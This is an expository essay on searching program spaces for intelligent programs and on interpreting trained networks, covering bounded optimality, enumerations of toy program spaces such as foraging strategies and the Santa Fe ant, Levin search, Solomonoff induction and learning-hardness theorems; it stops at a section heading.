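# Finding Intelligent Programs and Understanding Them: Program Search, Brain Simulation and the Interpretability of Trained Networks

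## What is being searched for, and what would it mean to understand it?

A computer program is a list of instructions, stored in a machine as a pattern of bits. A machine with a fixed amount of memory can hold only a finite number of patterns, so the set of programs it can run, its program space, is also finite. That set is enormous, and most of the programs in it are useless. But if the machine is large and fast enough, some of them play chess well, translate French or hold a conversation. One way to describe artificial intelligence research is as the search for those programs. A second line of research, interpretability, tries to work out how such a program does what it does. People usually understand what they have built, but they can find a program without understanding it by trying candidates and keeping what works, which is roughly how developers now make their most capable systems.

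### The best program for a given machine

Before anyone can search for an intelligent program, they have to say what would count as finding one. Economists and philosophers already had a standard, perfect rationality, which means always taking the action with the highest expected utility (the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). But working out the best action takes time, and circumstances can change before the answer is ready. An essay on the website Edge gives the example of pulling a pedestrian out of the path of a car, where a decision that takes more than a few seconds is of little use. The work also grows rapidly with the number of decisions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* reports an argument by the philosopher John Pollock that someone who faces 300 decisions in a week, with two options each, has 2^300 possible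 plans, or about 10^90, which is more than the estimated number of elementary particles in the universe.

In *Defining Intelligence* (2017), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that AI will never make progress if its aim is to build machines that maximise utility, because nobody can do that even in chess. Russell and Subramanian had already considered the obvious alternatives in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). One is to accept a program that gives the right answer eventually, but a chess program like that may take 10^50 times too long. Another is to require the machine to choose its thinking optimally too, spending effort only where it is worthwhile, but making that choice also takes thinking and is often the harder problem.

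Their own proposal was to stop grading actions and grade programs. Take a machine M with fixed speed and memory, and call the set of all programs it can run L_M. Take a class of environments **E**, with a probability for each, and a utility function that scores the whole history of what happens in one. (The score belongs to the designer. The program need not contain it.) Every program l then has a value V(l, M, **E**): run l on M in each environment, score the history that results, and average the scores by probability. The bounded-optimal program is

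l_opt = the l in L_M with the greatest V(l, M, **E**)

L_M is finite, so such a program must exist, though several may tie. For perfect rationality, the maximum is over every conceivable way of responding to what the agent perceives, including ways that no program on M could carry out in time.

Russell and Subramanian's example is a personal computer with 8 megabytes of program memory, playing chess under tournament rules against human grandmasters. Eight megabytes is 2^26 bits, so the memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with about twenty million digits. Far fewer of these play legal chess, and one or more of them would score best, though Russell and Subramanian did not identify which. The best program might well choose weaker moves than a complete search of the game would, but it would not lose on time.

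They did solve smaller cases. Suppose a machine has three ready-made rules for choosing an action. The first takes 2 seconds and earns 0.2, the second takes 5 seconds and earns 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds and earns 0.7. When a deadline arrives, the machine acts on the best rule it has finished. With a known deadline of 8 seconds, the best program is the third rule alone. If the deadline instead falls at random between 0 and 10 seconds, the third rule alone finishes in time in only 30% of cases and earns 0.21 on average. Running the first rule and then the second earns 0.25 on average, and no program does better. If the machine is twice as fast, the third rule alone is again the better of the two, earning 0.455 against 0.375. The best program is therefore defined only for a given machine and a given set of environments.

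Bounded optimality defines success but gives a searcher no guidance on where to look. Russell and Subramanian could prove optimality only for very simple designs, such as sequences of rules in a mail-sorting machine, and they expected the strict version to be hard to reach in larger program spaces. They therefore defined a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it does at least as well as any rival does on the original machine, once the environments are complex enough. The economist Herbert Simon had earlier proposed an alternative, that people with limited time should "satisfice", or take the first option that is good enough. The usual objection, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also raises, is that deciding what counts as good enough may be as hard as optimising. In practice, the people who search for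 intelligent programs all satisfice. Bounded optimality gives them a standard for comparing programs, but nobody has shown that any large system, such as a chess engine or language model, is the best its hardware could run.

The same idea applies to brains. Lieder (2020) describes a space of possible minds, only some of which a human brain has the resources to run, and uses the term "resource rationality" for the study of the best minds it can run. On this view, a well-designed program running on a human brain would make some of the well-known errors that people make, though Russell concedes that this result follows only if one makes enough assumptions.

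### In what sense a neural network is a program

Most of the programs that now lead in language and image recognition are neural networks, which do large amounts of arithmetic in layers. The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each dot in a picture. Each unit in the first layer, called a neuron by loose analogy with the brain, multiplies the inputs by its own set of numbers, adds up the products, and applies a simple fixed rule to the sum, such as replacing anything below zero with zero. Each later layer does the same with the results of the layer before it, and the last layer gives the output. The multipliers, called parameters or weights, stay the same from one input to the next, while the numbers the neurons produce, called activations, change with the input.

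A very small network shows what the weights do. It has two inputs, x and y, two neurons, and one output. The first neuron computes x − y, the second computes y − x, and both turn negative results into zero. The output adds the two, so the network computes the distance between x and y. For inputs 7 and 4, the neurons produce 3 and 0, and the output is 3. For 4 and 7, they produce 0 and 3, and the output is 3 again. If one of the six weights is changed so that the output subtracts the second neuron's result instead of adding it, the network keeps the same layout but becomes a program for plain subtraction, and the output for 4 and 7 is −3.

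This is why researchers call the layout the machine and the weights the program. Olah's 2022 note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares the architecture to the processor, the parameters to the compiled program, and the activations to the contents of memory while the program runs. The machine is virtual, and an ordinary chip simulates it. In Russell and Subramanian's terms, the architecture is M, and L_M is the set of all settings of the weights. That set is finite too, because the chip stores each weight in a fixed number of bits. With 16 bits for each of its six weights, even the toy network has 2^96 settings, and the largest language models of 2022 had hundreds of billions of weights.

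Developers find these weights by training the network rather than setting them by hand. They start from random weights, run the network on examples, and compute the loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones. They then shift all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, a method called gradient descent, and repeat. Training is thus a search through L_M that minimizes the loss instead of maximizing the utility function.

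### Predicting and explaining

Suppose the search succeeds and a good program turns up. What more could anyone want to know about it?

Predicting what a program will do is different from explaining how it works. If a program uses no chance, someone can predict its output perfectly by running a copy on the same input, but they learn nothing about how it works. Conversely, anyone who learned long multiplication at school knows exactly how a program for it could work, but still can't say what two twenty-digit numbers multiply to without working it out.

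An explanation is useful mostly because it covers cases nobody has tried. A picture of 20 by 20 dots, each black or white, can take 2^400 forms, so nobody could list what even a small image classifier does with every possible input. Olah points out that programmers have the same problem when they reverse engineer software without its source code, and that they solve it by reading the program, which is a finite description of what happens for all inputs. A network's weights are also such a description, if people can learn to read them. Trying to do this is called mechanistic interpretability. A review of the field, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), sets a very ambitious goal, which is a complete specification of the network's computation, potentially as explicit as pseudocode (an outline of a program written partly in ordinary English).

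The comparison with software is imperfect. Someone reverse engineering an ordinary compiled program is recovering source code that a person wrote, with named variables and a plan, whereas no such code ever existed for a trained network. People can hope that a readable account of the network exists anyway, but they have to check case by case.

In his book *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr gave the best-known account of what a full explanation would contain. His example is a supermarket cash register. The top level of explanation is what the machine computes and why. The register adds, because only addition meets all of shoppers' expectations of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total, and a refund cancels a purchase. The middle level is the procedure and the way of writing numbers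 that it depends on. The register might use decimal digits, add the last column first and carry. The bottom level is the physical device. A child with a pencil may follow the same procedure as the register with quite different hardware. The number of levels is not fixed, and Marr had earlier counted four in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976).

Marr thought that the top level mattered most. He wrote that trying to understand perception by studying only neurons is like trying to understand flight by studying only feathers. He also complained that early AI researchers mistook working programs for theories of the tasks they performed, when often the only way to find out whether a program could handle a given case was to run it. People had written those programs by hand, so writing a program does not guarantee an explanation either.

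Developers understand a trained network unevenly across Marr's three levels. At the bottom level, they can read every weight and activation, which brain scientists cannot do for a brain. At the top level, they know something about what the network computes because they chose the loss, although a network can score well on its training examples while computing something other than what they intended. They don't know the procedure in the middle. Marr advised starting from the problem and working down to the procedure. This works for the cash register because four conditions specify the problem, but nobody has a comparable list for holding a conversation. Studying the procedure may also teach us little. Russell and Subramanian warned that the best one may be "neither elegant nor illuminating", and they expected learning processes to play a large part in finding it.

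### Turing's child machine

Alan Turing (1950) had already described both halves of the problem when he asked how to program a computer to pass for a human in written conversation. He guessed that the program would need no more than about 10^9 binary digits. At his own rate of a thousand digits a day, about sixty people could write it in fifty years, provided they threw nothing away. He wanted a quicker method, so he suggested writing a simple program that simulates a child's mind, teaching it, seeing how well it learns, then trying another and keeping the better one. He compared this to evolution, with changes to the child machine as the mutations and the experimenter's judgment as natural selection. He also described learning itself as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher. He thought random trials would probably work better than a systematic search, since there are likely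 to be many satisfactory solutions and a systematic search may have to go through a large region containing none of them first.

In the same pages Turing remarks that the teacher of such a machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though the teacher can still predict the pupil's behavior to some extent. He contrasts this with ordinary computing, where one aims for a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. He adds that most programs we could put into a machine would do things we cannot make sense of at all.

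There is some tension between Turing's two remarks. He expected his method to be faster than evolution partly because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will cure it. But tracing a cause requires some knowledge of what goes on inside the machine, and he expected the teacher mostly to lack that knowledge. Gradient descent avoids this difficulty by supplying a useful change to every weight without anyone diagnosing the weakness, so the search can make great progress without the searcher learning how the network works.

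Russell and Subramanian's definition explains why the ignorance persists. A program's value V depends only on which actions it produces and when. Two programs that take the same actions at the same moments therefore have the same value, even if one is easy to read and the other impossible to follow. A search that selects on behaviour therefore delivers a working program without an explanation of how it works. Developers could add readability to the score if they knew how to measure it. Readable programs might sometimes win anyway, if clarity tends to go with being short or with coping well in new situations, but selecting on behaviour doesn't ensure this.

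## How many programs can a small machine run, and how few of them behave well?

The number of possible programs grows very quickly with their length. There are 128^10 possible strings of ten ASCII characters, about 1.2 × 10^21, and *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) uses this figure to show why testing every program written as text is hopeless. But if the machine is small enough, researchers can test every program it could run and count the good ones. They have done this for a few toy problems, two of which give some idea of how rare good programs are and how odd many of them look.

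### Every strategy with up to five states

In *A vast space of compact strategies for effective decisions*, the neuroscientists Ma and Hermundstad (2024) studied a task that experimenters have given to people, monkeys, rodents and flies. An animal repeatedly chooses between a left port and a right port, and may get a reward each time. In the version they analysed, the better port gives a reward 40% of the time and the worse one 10%. At each step the two ports have a 5% chance of swapping, and the animal gets no signal when they do.

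A program for this task consists of a few internal states, and its only memory is which state it is in. Each state is labeled left or right, which determines the next choice. Each state also has two arrows leading out of it, one to follow after a reward and one after no reward.

With M states, there are 2^M ways to assign the labels. There are 2M arrows, and each can point to any of the M states, so there are M^(2M) ways to draw them. The number of programs is therefore

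2^M × M^(2M)

There are 4 × 16 = 64 possible programs with two states and 32 × 9,765,625 = 312.5 million with five. A program with thirty states is still very small, but there are about 4.6 × 10^97 of them.

Most of these programs are duplicates or useless, and the two-state case is small enough to check by hand. Of the 64 programs, half give both states the same label, so they always choose the same port, as a one-state program would. The other 32 come in pairs that differ only in which state is listed first, which leaves 16. In each of these, one state chooses left and the other chooses right, and each state has four options, because the program can stay or switch after a reward and stay or switch after no reward. If it stays in both cases, it never leaves that state. Excluding that option leaves three per state, so nine programs. Some of the nine are mirror images of each other, and the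 task treats left and right alike, so only six differ. One of the six changes port at every step, rewarded or not. Ma and Hermundstad drop such programs because the chance of finding them in a given state never settles to a fixed value, which leaves five.

They used a computer to apply the same rules to the larger programs. Five states can be ordered in 120 ways, and swapping left and right doubles that, so removing these two kinds of repetition cuts the count by a factor of about 240. Removing programs with traps, cycles or states that could be merged without changing the behaviour cuts it by a further factor of about five. This leaves 263,428 of the 312.5 million five-state programs, and 268,536 programs of all sizes up to five states. Ma and Hermundstad describe doing the same for six states as difficult and for seven as infeasible.

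Ma and Hermundstad then calculated how much each program earns in the long run. Choosing at random earns 25 rewards per hundred choices. The best two-state program follows a rule many people would think of, staying after a win and switching after a loss, and earns 27.8. The best five-state program earns 30.4, and the best possible strategy, with unlimited memory, earns 31.6. They call a program good if it earns more than the best two-state program, though their count of good programs also includes that one.

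| Maximum number of states | Different programs | Good programs | Good programs with a Bayesian structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 1 (20%) | 1 |
| 3 | 129 | 4 (3.1%) | 4 |
| 4 | 5,108 | 108 (2.1%) | 26 |
| 5 | 268,536 | 4,230 (1.6%) | 58 |

### What the good programs look like

The last column of the table matters most for understanding the programs a search finds. A theorist would start this task from probability theory. The strategy is to keep a running belief about which port is better, revise it after every outcome using Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence), and choose the port that currently looks better. With unlimited precision, no strategy earns more. To fit this strategy into a small machine, the theorist divides the range of possible beliefs into a few equal slices, makes each slice a state, and draws each arrow to the slice where the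 revised belief would fall, or to one next to it. The resulting programs are easy to read because their states run in order from "confident it's the left" to "confident it's the right", and each outcome moves the program along that line.

Of the 4,230 good programs with up to five states, only 58 have this Bayesian structure. All the good programs with up to three states have it, so someone who stopped counting there would have concluded that good programs are Bayesian. The states of the other good programs can't be ordered by degree of confidence. A looser way of dividing up the beliefs would probably count some more programs as Bayesian, but it would have to add a great many to change the conclusion that most good programs are not.

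Watching the programs at work doesn't help much in telling them apart either. Ma and Hermundstad calculated how often each program produces each of the roughly one million possible ten-step records, where a step is a win or a loss followed by staying or switching. From this they calculated how often an observer who saw one record would correctly guess which program had produced it. They tested 4,492 programs, the good ones plus 262 weaker ones added for another purpose, and class 3,840 of them as indistinguishable from the rest. This is a statistical label with a somewhat arbitrary cutoff, and a longer record would let an observer separate more of the programs, since the exact duplicates had already been removed. Of the programs tested, 1,452 behave much like the Bayesian ones without having a Bayesian structure, so an observer watching one might reasonably infer that it keeps track of a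 belief and be wrong about how it works.

Ma and Hermundstad could describe even the unfamiliar programs by breaking their behaviour into short loops that a program can repeat indefinitely, such as staying after a loss, staying after a win, then switching after each of two further losses. Twenty-two loops were enough for the programs with a Bayesian structure, and the 561 most distinctive programs needed another 166. A list of loops is a decent summary of what a program does, but it doesn't explain why the program earns well, and two programs can produce the same sequences from different loops. The researchers expect brains to vary even more, because many different networks of neurons could run the same program, much as simulations of a lobster's stomach circuit produce similar activity from very different settings.

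Good programs are rare in this space, but nearly all of them can be reached from one another by moving one arrow or relabeling one state at a time, passing only through other good programs. The 262 weaker programs were needed only to connect the remaining good ones.

Ma and Hermundstad used these links in a search that started from two small programs. In each round, the search tried every possible single change to the programs it had selected, added the results to a reserve, and picked a few of the best from there to change next. After sixteen rounds, it had tested 10% of the space and found 70% of the good programs. Testing the same number at random would have found about 10% of them.

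### An ant on a trail

In the second, harder example, an artificial ant walks on a grid and has to eat all the food along a winding trail with gaps in it, called the Santa Fe trail, within 600 time steps. The ant's program is a tree built from three actions (move forward, turn left and turn right), a test that does one thing if there is food directly ahead and another if there isn't, and two instructions for doing things in sequence, one for two things and one for three. The size of a program is the number of items in its tree. When the ant finishes the program, it starts again from the top.

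There are 18 programs of size three. The best two move the ant forward if there is food ahead and otherwise turn it, one to the left and the other to the right. Both work until the first gap in the food, where the ant turns on the spot forever.

Langdon and Poli analysed this program space in *Why Ants Are Hard* (1998), and *Solving the Artificial Ant on the Santa Fe Trail Problem* (Christensen and Oppacher, 2007) gives the complete counts by size. None of the 636,843 programs of size ten or less eats all the food. At size eleven, 12 of 2,554,416 do, or about one in 213,000. At size twelve, 48 of 13,712,490 do, or about one in 286,000. According to Langdon and Poli, the share of programs that eat all the food changes only slowly with size, and the effort they reported for random sampling at size 18 implies a share of very roughly one in 100,000.

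The ant's successful programs are also harder to reach by small steps. Langdon and Poli call the space "highly deceptive", because for the simplest solutions a search has to assemble large pieces before any of them scores above average. Genetic programming, which breeds new programs from the better ones, therefore gains almost nothing over random sampling, at least in its standard form. Christensen and Oppacher estimated that the method has to test about 440,000 programs for a 99% chance of success, while random sampling at size 18 needs about 450,000.

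### Counting selection in bits

Shares like 1.6% and one in 213,000 are easier to compare on a logarithmic scale. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Optimization* (2008) suggests finding the share of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one obtained, then taking the base-2 logarithm of one over that share. The result is in bits, each of which stands for one halving of the candidates, so a target of one in a million is worth about 20 bits. Biologists use a closely related measure called functional information, which *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* credits to Szostak and coworkers.

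On this scale, finding a good foraging program takes about 6 bits of selection, because 268,536 divided by 4,230 is about 63, or roughly 2^6. Finding a successful ant takes about 18 bits (17.7 at size eleven and 18.1 at size twelve). Bits measure how rare a target is, but the difficulty of finding it also depends on the search method. Drawing programs at random would take about 63 tries on average to find a good forager and over 200,000 to find a successful ant of size eleven. A search that follows links from one good program to the next may need far fewer tries, and a badly designed one may need more.

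These figures for foraging and trail-following depend on choices the researchers made, as well as on the tasks themselves. For example, raising the threshold for a good forager from beating a simple rule to being the single best of the 268,536 programs raises the figure from 6 bits to 18, even though the space and the task stay the same.

The share of good programs depends just as much on the task. Ma and Hermundstad got their 1.6% using payoffs and a swapping rate that leave a wide gap between the simple rule and the best possible strategy, which they chose so that there would be many good programs to study. If the ports swap much more often, the simple rule does about as well as any strategy can, and the set of good programs shrinks sharply.

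The share of programs that succeed also depends on the language they are written in. Christensen and Oppacher took the two best programs of size three and turned what they had in common into a new instruction, which moves forward if there is food ahead and otherwise does X, where the programmer chooses X. With the same ant, trail and time limit, 1,172 of the 15,538,719 programs of size eleven then succeeded, or about one in 13,000, which is a target of about 14 bits instead of 18. After they added two more instructions in the same way, 13 of 37,209 programs of size seven succeeded, or about 11.5 bits. Reaching a 99% chance of success then took 20,696 tests, including the work of finding the new instructions, compared with about 1.45 million for the same kind of random search in the original language.

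Whoever chooses a convenient language has in effect done part of the search in advance, though there may be a limit to how much this can save. Silva (2026), in the preprint *The program is still there*, considers searches that learn about a candidate only from its score, and argues that each bit of structure built into such a search removes at most one bit of the remaining search. The proof covers a worst case, in which the score gives credit only for complete success. The ant's score is more helpful because a program that eats part of the food gets partial credit. Christensen and Oppacher found their first new instruction by testing just 21 programs, and it saved them four bits.

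For these reasons, the forager and the ant are a poor basis for estimating how rare a program for chess or conversation is. The share of good foragers falls from one in five to one in 63 as the limit rises from two states to five, while the share of successful ants changes only slowly with program size. There is also no agreed language, task or threshold for general intelligence, and changing any one of these can change the estimate by many bits. The counts do support the more modest conclusion that even on trivial tasks, most programs perform badly and a search has to rule out many of them.

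### Many programs for one behaviour

The foraging count fell from 312.5 million five-state programs to 263,428 because most were copies or useless. Other program spaces contain copies too. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a small table of rules. *Castor Ministerialis* (2025) counts (4n+4)^(2n) such machines with n states, or about 6.3 × 10^13 for five states. Many behave identically because they differ only in the order of their states, or because two of their states do the same thing and could be merged. People who search this space therefore try to test at least one machine of each type and skip the copies.

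Langdon studied simple programs that run a fixed list of instructions, and proved that as they get longer, the mix of functions they compute settles towards a fixed distribution. Most long programs compute constants, which are useless because the output is the same whatever the input. Intuitively, a long random program keeps overwriting its memory, so it is likely to erase its input eventually.

Neural networks also have copies. The toy network that computes the distance between two numbers has 2^96 possible settings. If its two inputs can only be 0 or 1, and any output above zero counts as a yes, it has four possible inputs with two possible answers to each. It can therefore compute at most 2^4, or 16, different functions. On average, each function it can compute has at least 2^92 settings, or about 5 × 10^27.

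Some of these copies are easy to construct. Swapping the two neurons, along with their weights, leaves the output unchanged, and so does doubling the weights going into a neuron and halving the weight coming out. A layer of 1,000 neurons can be put in 1000! orders, a number with 2,568 digits, and every order computes the same function.

A large network therefore has far fewer functions than weight settings, but the number of functions may still be enormous. The largest language models of 2022 had hundreds of billions of weights, so at 16 bits each the number of settings has around a trillion digits. Their layers had tens of thousands of neurons rather than 1,000, so we divide by a number with hundreds of thousands of digits for each layer, but the result still has around a trillion digits. Nobody can count the remaining functions by listing them, the way Ma and Hermundstad did for their foragers.

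But *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) offers a way to estimate how much of the space behaves almost like one particular network. The method estimates the size of the region around the trained weights in which the network's behaviour hardly changes, then calculates the chance that random weights would fall in that region. The logarithm of one over that chance is the selection in bits. One of the paper's test cases is Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights. Because the method measures only the region around one set of trained weights, the estimate leaves out reordered copies of the network elsewhere in the space.

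Anyone explaining a trained network is therefore studying one of a vast number of weight settings that would have done the same job. Some of what they find, such as which neuron in a layer performs which function, comes from the random initial weights and has nothing to do with the task.

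## Why can a computer not simply try programs one after another?

Ma and Hermundstad's computer tried every forager with up to five states. In principle, a computer could look for a program that holds a conversation in the same way, by running programs from the shortest upwards, checking each one's answer, and stopping at the first success. In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a careful version of this search. For any problem whose answers are easy to check, it finds a solution if some program can produce one, and no other method is faster by more than a constant factor. Nobody uses it to look for intelligent programs, because that constant is astronomically large.

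### Giving every program a share of the time

Suppose someone has two programs for the same problem and doesn't know which is faster. They can run both at half speed and stop when either one gives a correct answer, which takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone. The introductory guide *Algorithmic Information Theory* starts from this case and extends it to all programs. Infinitely many programs can't have equal shares of the running time, so a program p that is l(p) bits long gets a share of 2^(−l(p)).

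The shares must not add up to more than the whole, so the programs need a code in which no program is the beginning of another. The programs 0, 10, 110 and 111 form such a code, with shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. If p needs time t to produce its answer, including the time to check it, the search finds that answer within

2^(l(p)) × t

*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) gives this bound and explains that the search has to check every answer because an arbitrary program can output anything.

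An ordinary computer has to take turns between programs, and *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) gives the procedure. The computer starts with a budget of T steps and runs each program p whose length l(p) is at most log2 T bits for T × 2^(−l(p)) steps. It then doubles T and starts again from the beginning. With a budget of 1,024 steps, each 3-bit program gets 128 steps and each 10-bit program gets one. Despite the restarts, roughly half the total time goes into the last round.

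For a 10-bit program that needs 1,000 steps, the bound is about a million steps, which a modern computer can run in a fraction of a second. A 100-bit program is only as long as about twelve characters of text, but if it runs for one second, the bound is 2^100 seconds, or about 10^30, roughly three trillion times the age of the universe. A billion computers, each a billion times faster, would reduce the time to 40,000 years, but with a program 60 bits longer they would again need about 10^30 seconds. For a conversation program of the length Turing guessed, 10^9 bits, the factor 2^(l(p)) has about 300 million digits.

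### Optimal up to a constant

The factor 2^(l(p)) depends only on the length of the program, so it stays the same however large the problem gets. For example, nobody knows the fastest method for splitting a number into its prime factors, though anyone can check an answer by multiplying the factors together. If the fastest method is a program of 1,000 bits, Levin search, which a student could write today, would take at most about 2^1000 times as long as that program on every number. If the running time of today's methods grows faster than that of the unknown program, Levin search is faster than all of them on large enough numbers.

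Computer scientists often compare methods by how fast their running time grows, ignoring constant factors. By that standard, no method beats Levin search on problems of this kind. But Schmidhuber (2002) objects in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* that constants beyond 2^500 don't even make sense within this universe, so the method is an academic exercise as it stands.

Hutter found a way to remove the huge factor. His method searches through proofs as well as programs, and runs a program only once it has a proof that the program computes the right thing within a certain time. The method takes at most about five times as long as the fastest program with such a proof, plus a delay that does not depend on the size of the problem. But the bound on the delay more than doubles with every extra bit in the proof, so for a proof of 1,000 bits the bound is over 2^1000 steps. Hutter says that his theorem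 doesn't help at all with poorly specified problems, and holding a conversation is one of those.

### Programs that never stop

A search that waited for each program to finish would get stuck at the first one that runs forever. It can't remove such programs in advance either, because Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If there were a program that could do this, someone could write a second program that uses the first to predict its own behavior, then runs forever if the prediction is "stops" and stops if the prediction is "runs forever". The prediction would be wrong either way, so the first program can't exist.

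Levin search avoids this problem by running each program for a limited number of steps per round, much as the 600-step limit ended the runs of ants that would have turned on the spot forever.

On a machine with fixed memory, a searcher can in principle tell which programs never stop. A memory of n bits has 2^n states, so a program still running after 2^n steps must have returned to an earlier state and, if it gets no new input, will repeat itself forever. But for the chess computer with 8 megabytes, that number of steps has about twenty million digits. In practice, a searcher picks a much lower limit and sometimes throws away a program that would have succeeded a little later.

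### The ideal learner

The halting problem does more damage to Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. It considers every program whose output begins with the data seen so far, gives each a weight of 2^(−l(p)), and lets them vote on what comes next. Suppose the data are 0101010101, a 20-bit program prints 01 forever, and a 35-bit program prints the same ten digits and then only ones. The shorter program has 2^15, or 32,768, times the weight of the longer one, so between these two the vote goes overwhelmingly to 0. (The lengths are invented for the example.)

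This method would learn from very little data. According to *Computable Artificial General Intelligence* (Bennett, 2022), if the data follow a fixed rule, the number of wrong predictions is at most a multiple of the length of the shortest program for that rule. For a 100-bit rule, that might mean a few hundred mistakes, whereas Levin search might need 10^30 seconds. But the vote can't be computed exactly, because a program that has printed nothing for a year may still print the right data tomorrow, and no general method can determine whether it will. A computer can keep improving its estimate of the weights, but it can't in general determine how far off the estimate still is.

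Hutter's AIXI is an agent that uses the same weights to choose actions. It considers every program that could be generating what it perceives, including its rewards, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. This is perfect rationality again, with a particular probability for each environment, and no computer can run it. Bennett says that AIXI may be the only mathematical account of general intelligence with a proof of optimality, in the sense that no agent can do better in one environment without doing worse in another. But Bennett also reports a later finding that AIXI's performance depends on the reference machine, in effect the language used to measure program length. AIXI may not be the best agent if the intelligence test uses a different language.

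A computer could in principle run one version of AIXI. Hutter says this version does better than any other agent limited to time t and length l, and that it needs computing time of the order of t × 2^l. If the other agents are 100 bits long and compute for one second before each action, that is about 10^30 seconds per action. This version does not solve Russell and Subramanian's problem of finding the best program for a given machine, because it would need a far faster machine than the other agents do.

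### What it costs to check for intelligence

These bounds also underestimate how long a search for intelligence would take, because they assume that checking a program is quick. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) adapts Levin search to tasks that involve chance, where one trial isn't enough to tell whether a program is good and the number of trials needed varies.

The foragers show how many choices it can take to compare two programs. The best five-state program earns only 2.6 more rewards per hundred choices than the best two-state program. Someone who could only watch the better program forage would need to see well over a thousand choices before the gap was twice the typical error due to chance. Ma and Hermundstad could calculate the long-run earnings instead, but only because they had a complete mathematical description of the task.

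Nobody has such a description for conversation. If testing each candidate takes an hour of conversation, the bound for the 100-bit program rises from about 10^30 seconds to about 5 × 10^33. A better computer wouldn't make a human judge any faster. A sensible searcher would reject most candidates much sooner, since nearly all of them print nonsense or nothing. But even at a microsecond each, going through 2^100 candidates would take about 4 × 10^16 years.

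A shorter test takes less computing time, but the search may then find the wrong program. A search that favours short programs tends to stop at the simplest one that passes the test, which need not be intelligent. If the test consists of three sums, a program that stores three answers may well be shorter than one that can add. Bennett makes a similar point about lookup tables, which can imitate any skill given enough memory and advance knowledge of the situations, but fail in a new situation. So a good test has to cover a wide range of situations that the candidate can't have stored, and that requires long trials in a rich environment.

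### Minsky on searching without a slope

Researchers saw early on that blind search was hopeless. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Marvin Minsky (1961) wrote that going through all the possibilities takes too long for any problem worthy of the name, even though a machine could in principle solve every problem with a checkable answer this way. He wrote that a full search involves about 10^40 move choices in checkers and about 10^120 in chess. Even if all the particles in the galaxy formed one very fast parallel computer, it could not finish the chess search in any reasonable time.

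The obvious improvement is to use information about partial success. Minsky described hill-climbing, in which the machine makes small changes to its current attempt, finds which direction improves the score, and moves that way. This is attractive because the effort of finding the right direction grows only in proportion to the number of things the machine can adjust. But besides a score, hill-climbing needs a space in which nearby attempts do about equally well, so that the machine can use a good attempt to decide where to look next.

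Minsky thought that for really hard problems, finding any significant hill at all was a bigger difficulty for hill-climbing than the usual worry, getting stuck on a small hill when there is a higher one elsewhere. A small change often has either no effect or a huge one, so the landscape consists mostly of flat regions, which he called mesas. A machine that takes small steps on a mesa wanders about and learns nothing.

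Minsky's main example was a system by R. M. Friedberg that tried to write 64-instruction programs for a very simple simulated computer. One task was to compute the AND of two bits, which is 1 only if both bits are 1. Whenever a program succeeded, the system made its individual instructions more likely to appear again in the same places. The system solved some extremely simple problems, but it took about 1,000 times longer than pure chance. Later changes improved it until it was only a little worse than chance, and Minsky argued that they helped only by making the search more random. An instruction is useful only in combination with others, so rewarding instructions one at a time gives credit to the wrong things.

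Minsky concluded that simple mechanisms such as hill-climbing were unlikely to produce an efficient, general problem solver. Gradient descent is a kind of hill-climbing, and the success of large neural networks makes his conclusion look too pessimistic. But his account of mesas still fits many program spaces, including the ant's but not the foragers'.

### Do theorems rule out a better search?

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved the no-free-lunch theorem, which states that all search methods do equally well on average over every possible way of scoring the candidates, as long as they never test the same candidate twice. This and other famous theorems seem to imply that no clever search can work.

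For example, suppose three programs each either work or fail, and we treat all eight possible patterns as equally likely. If the first program fails, four patterns remain, in which the other two work or fail in every combination. The failure therefore doesn't help us choose which program to try next, so no rule for choosing can be better than another.

The theorem has little bearing on the real world because almost all the patterns it averages over are noise. A full list of which programs work, out of a million, takes a million bits, and fewer than one such list in a thousand can be shortened by even 11 bits. The patterns people meet in practice are full of regularities that a search can use. Ma and Hermundstad's search did far better than random testing, which would be impossible if a good program's performance gave no clue to how well it would work with one arrow changed. The theorem does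 rule out a search that beats random guessing without any assumption about the problem. Solomonoff's weights also rest on such an assumption, namely that the world probably follows short rules.

A second group of results concerns learning from examples. *Training a 3-Node Neural Network Is NP-Complete* (1988), by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest, considers a network with any number of inputs, two neurons in the middle and one at the output. Deciding whether any setting of the weights makes this network classify every training example correctly is NP-complete, so a method that was always fast would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems with no known fast method.

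This result concerns the worst possible examples and a network of one fixed size. A larger network can make the same job easy. If the inputs are yes-or-no and there is a separate neuron for each training example, one can set each neuron to respond to its own example. But such a network has only memorised the examples and has learned nothing that applies to new ones.

In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1989), Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant built functions out of ciphers. A small circuit can compute such a function, but anyone who could learn from examples to predict it even slightly better than chance could also break the cipher. This holds whatever kind of program the learner uses to make the predictions, so a bigger network doesn't help.

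The usual reply is that this is again a worst case. People design ciphers so that examples reveal nothing, and there is no reason to think that language or vision works like that. I think the reply is right that the existence of hard cases doesn't show that the cases we care about are hard. But it doesn't show that they are easy either. The best evidence that they are easy is that training has worked on them.

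### The language does much of the work

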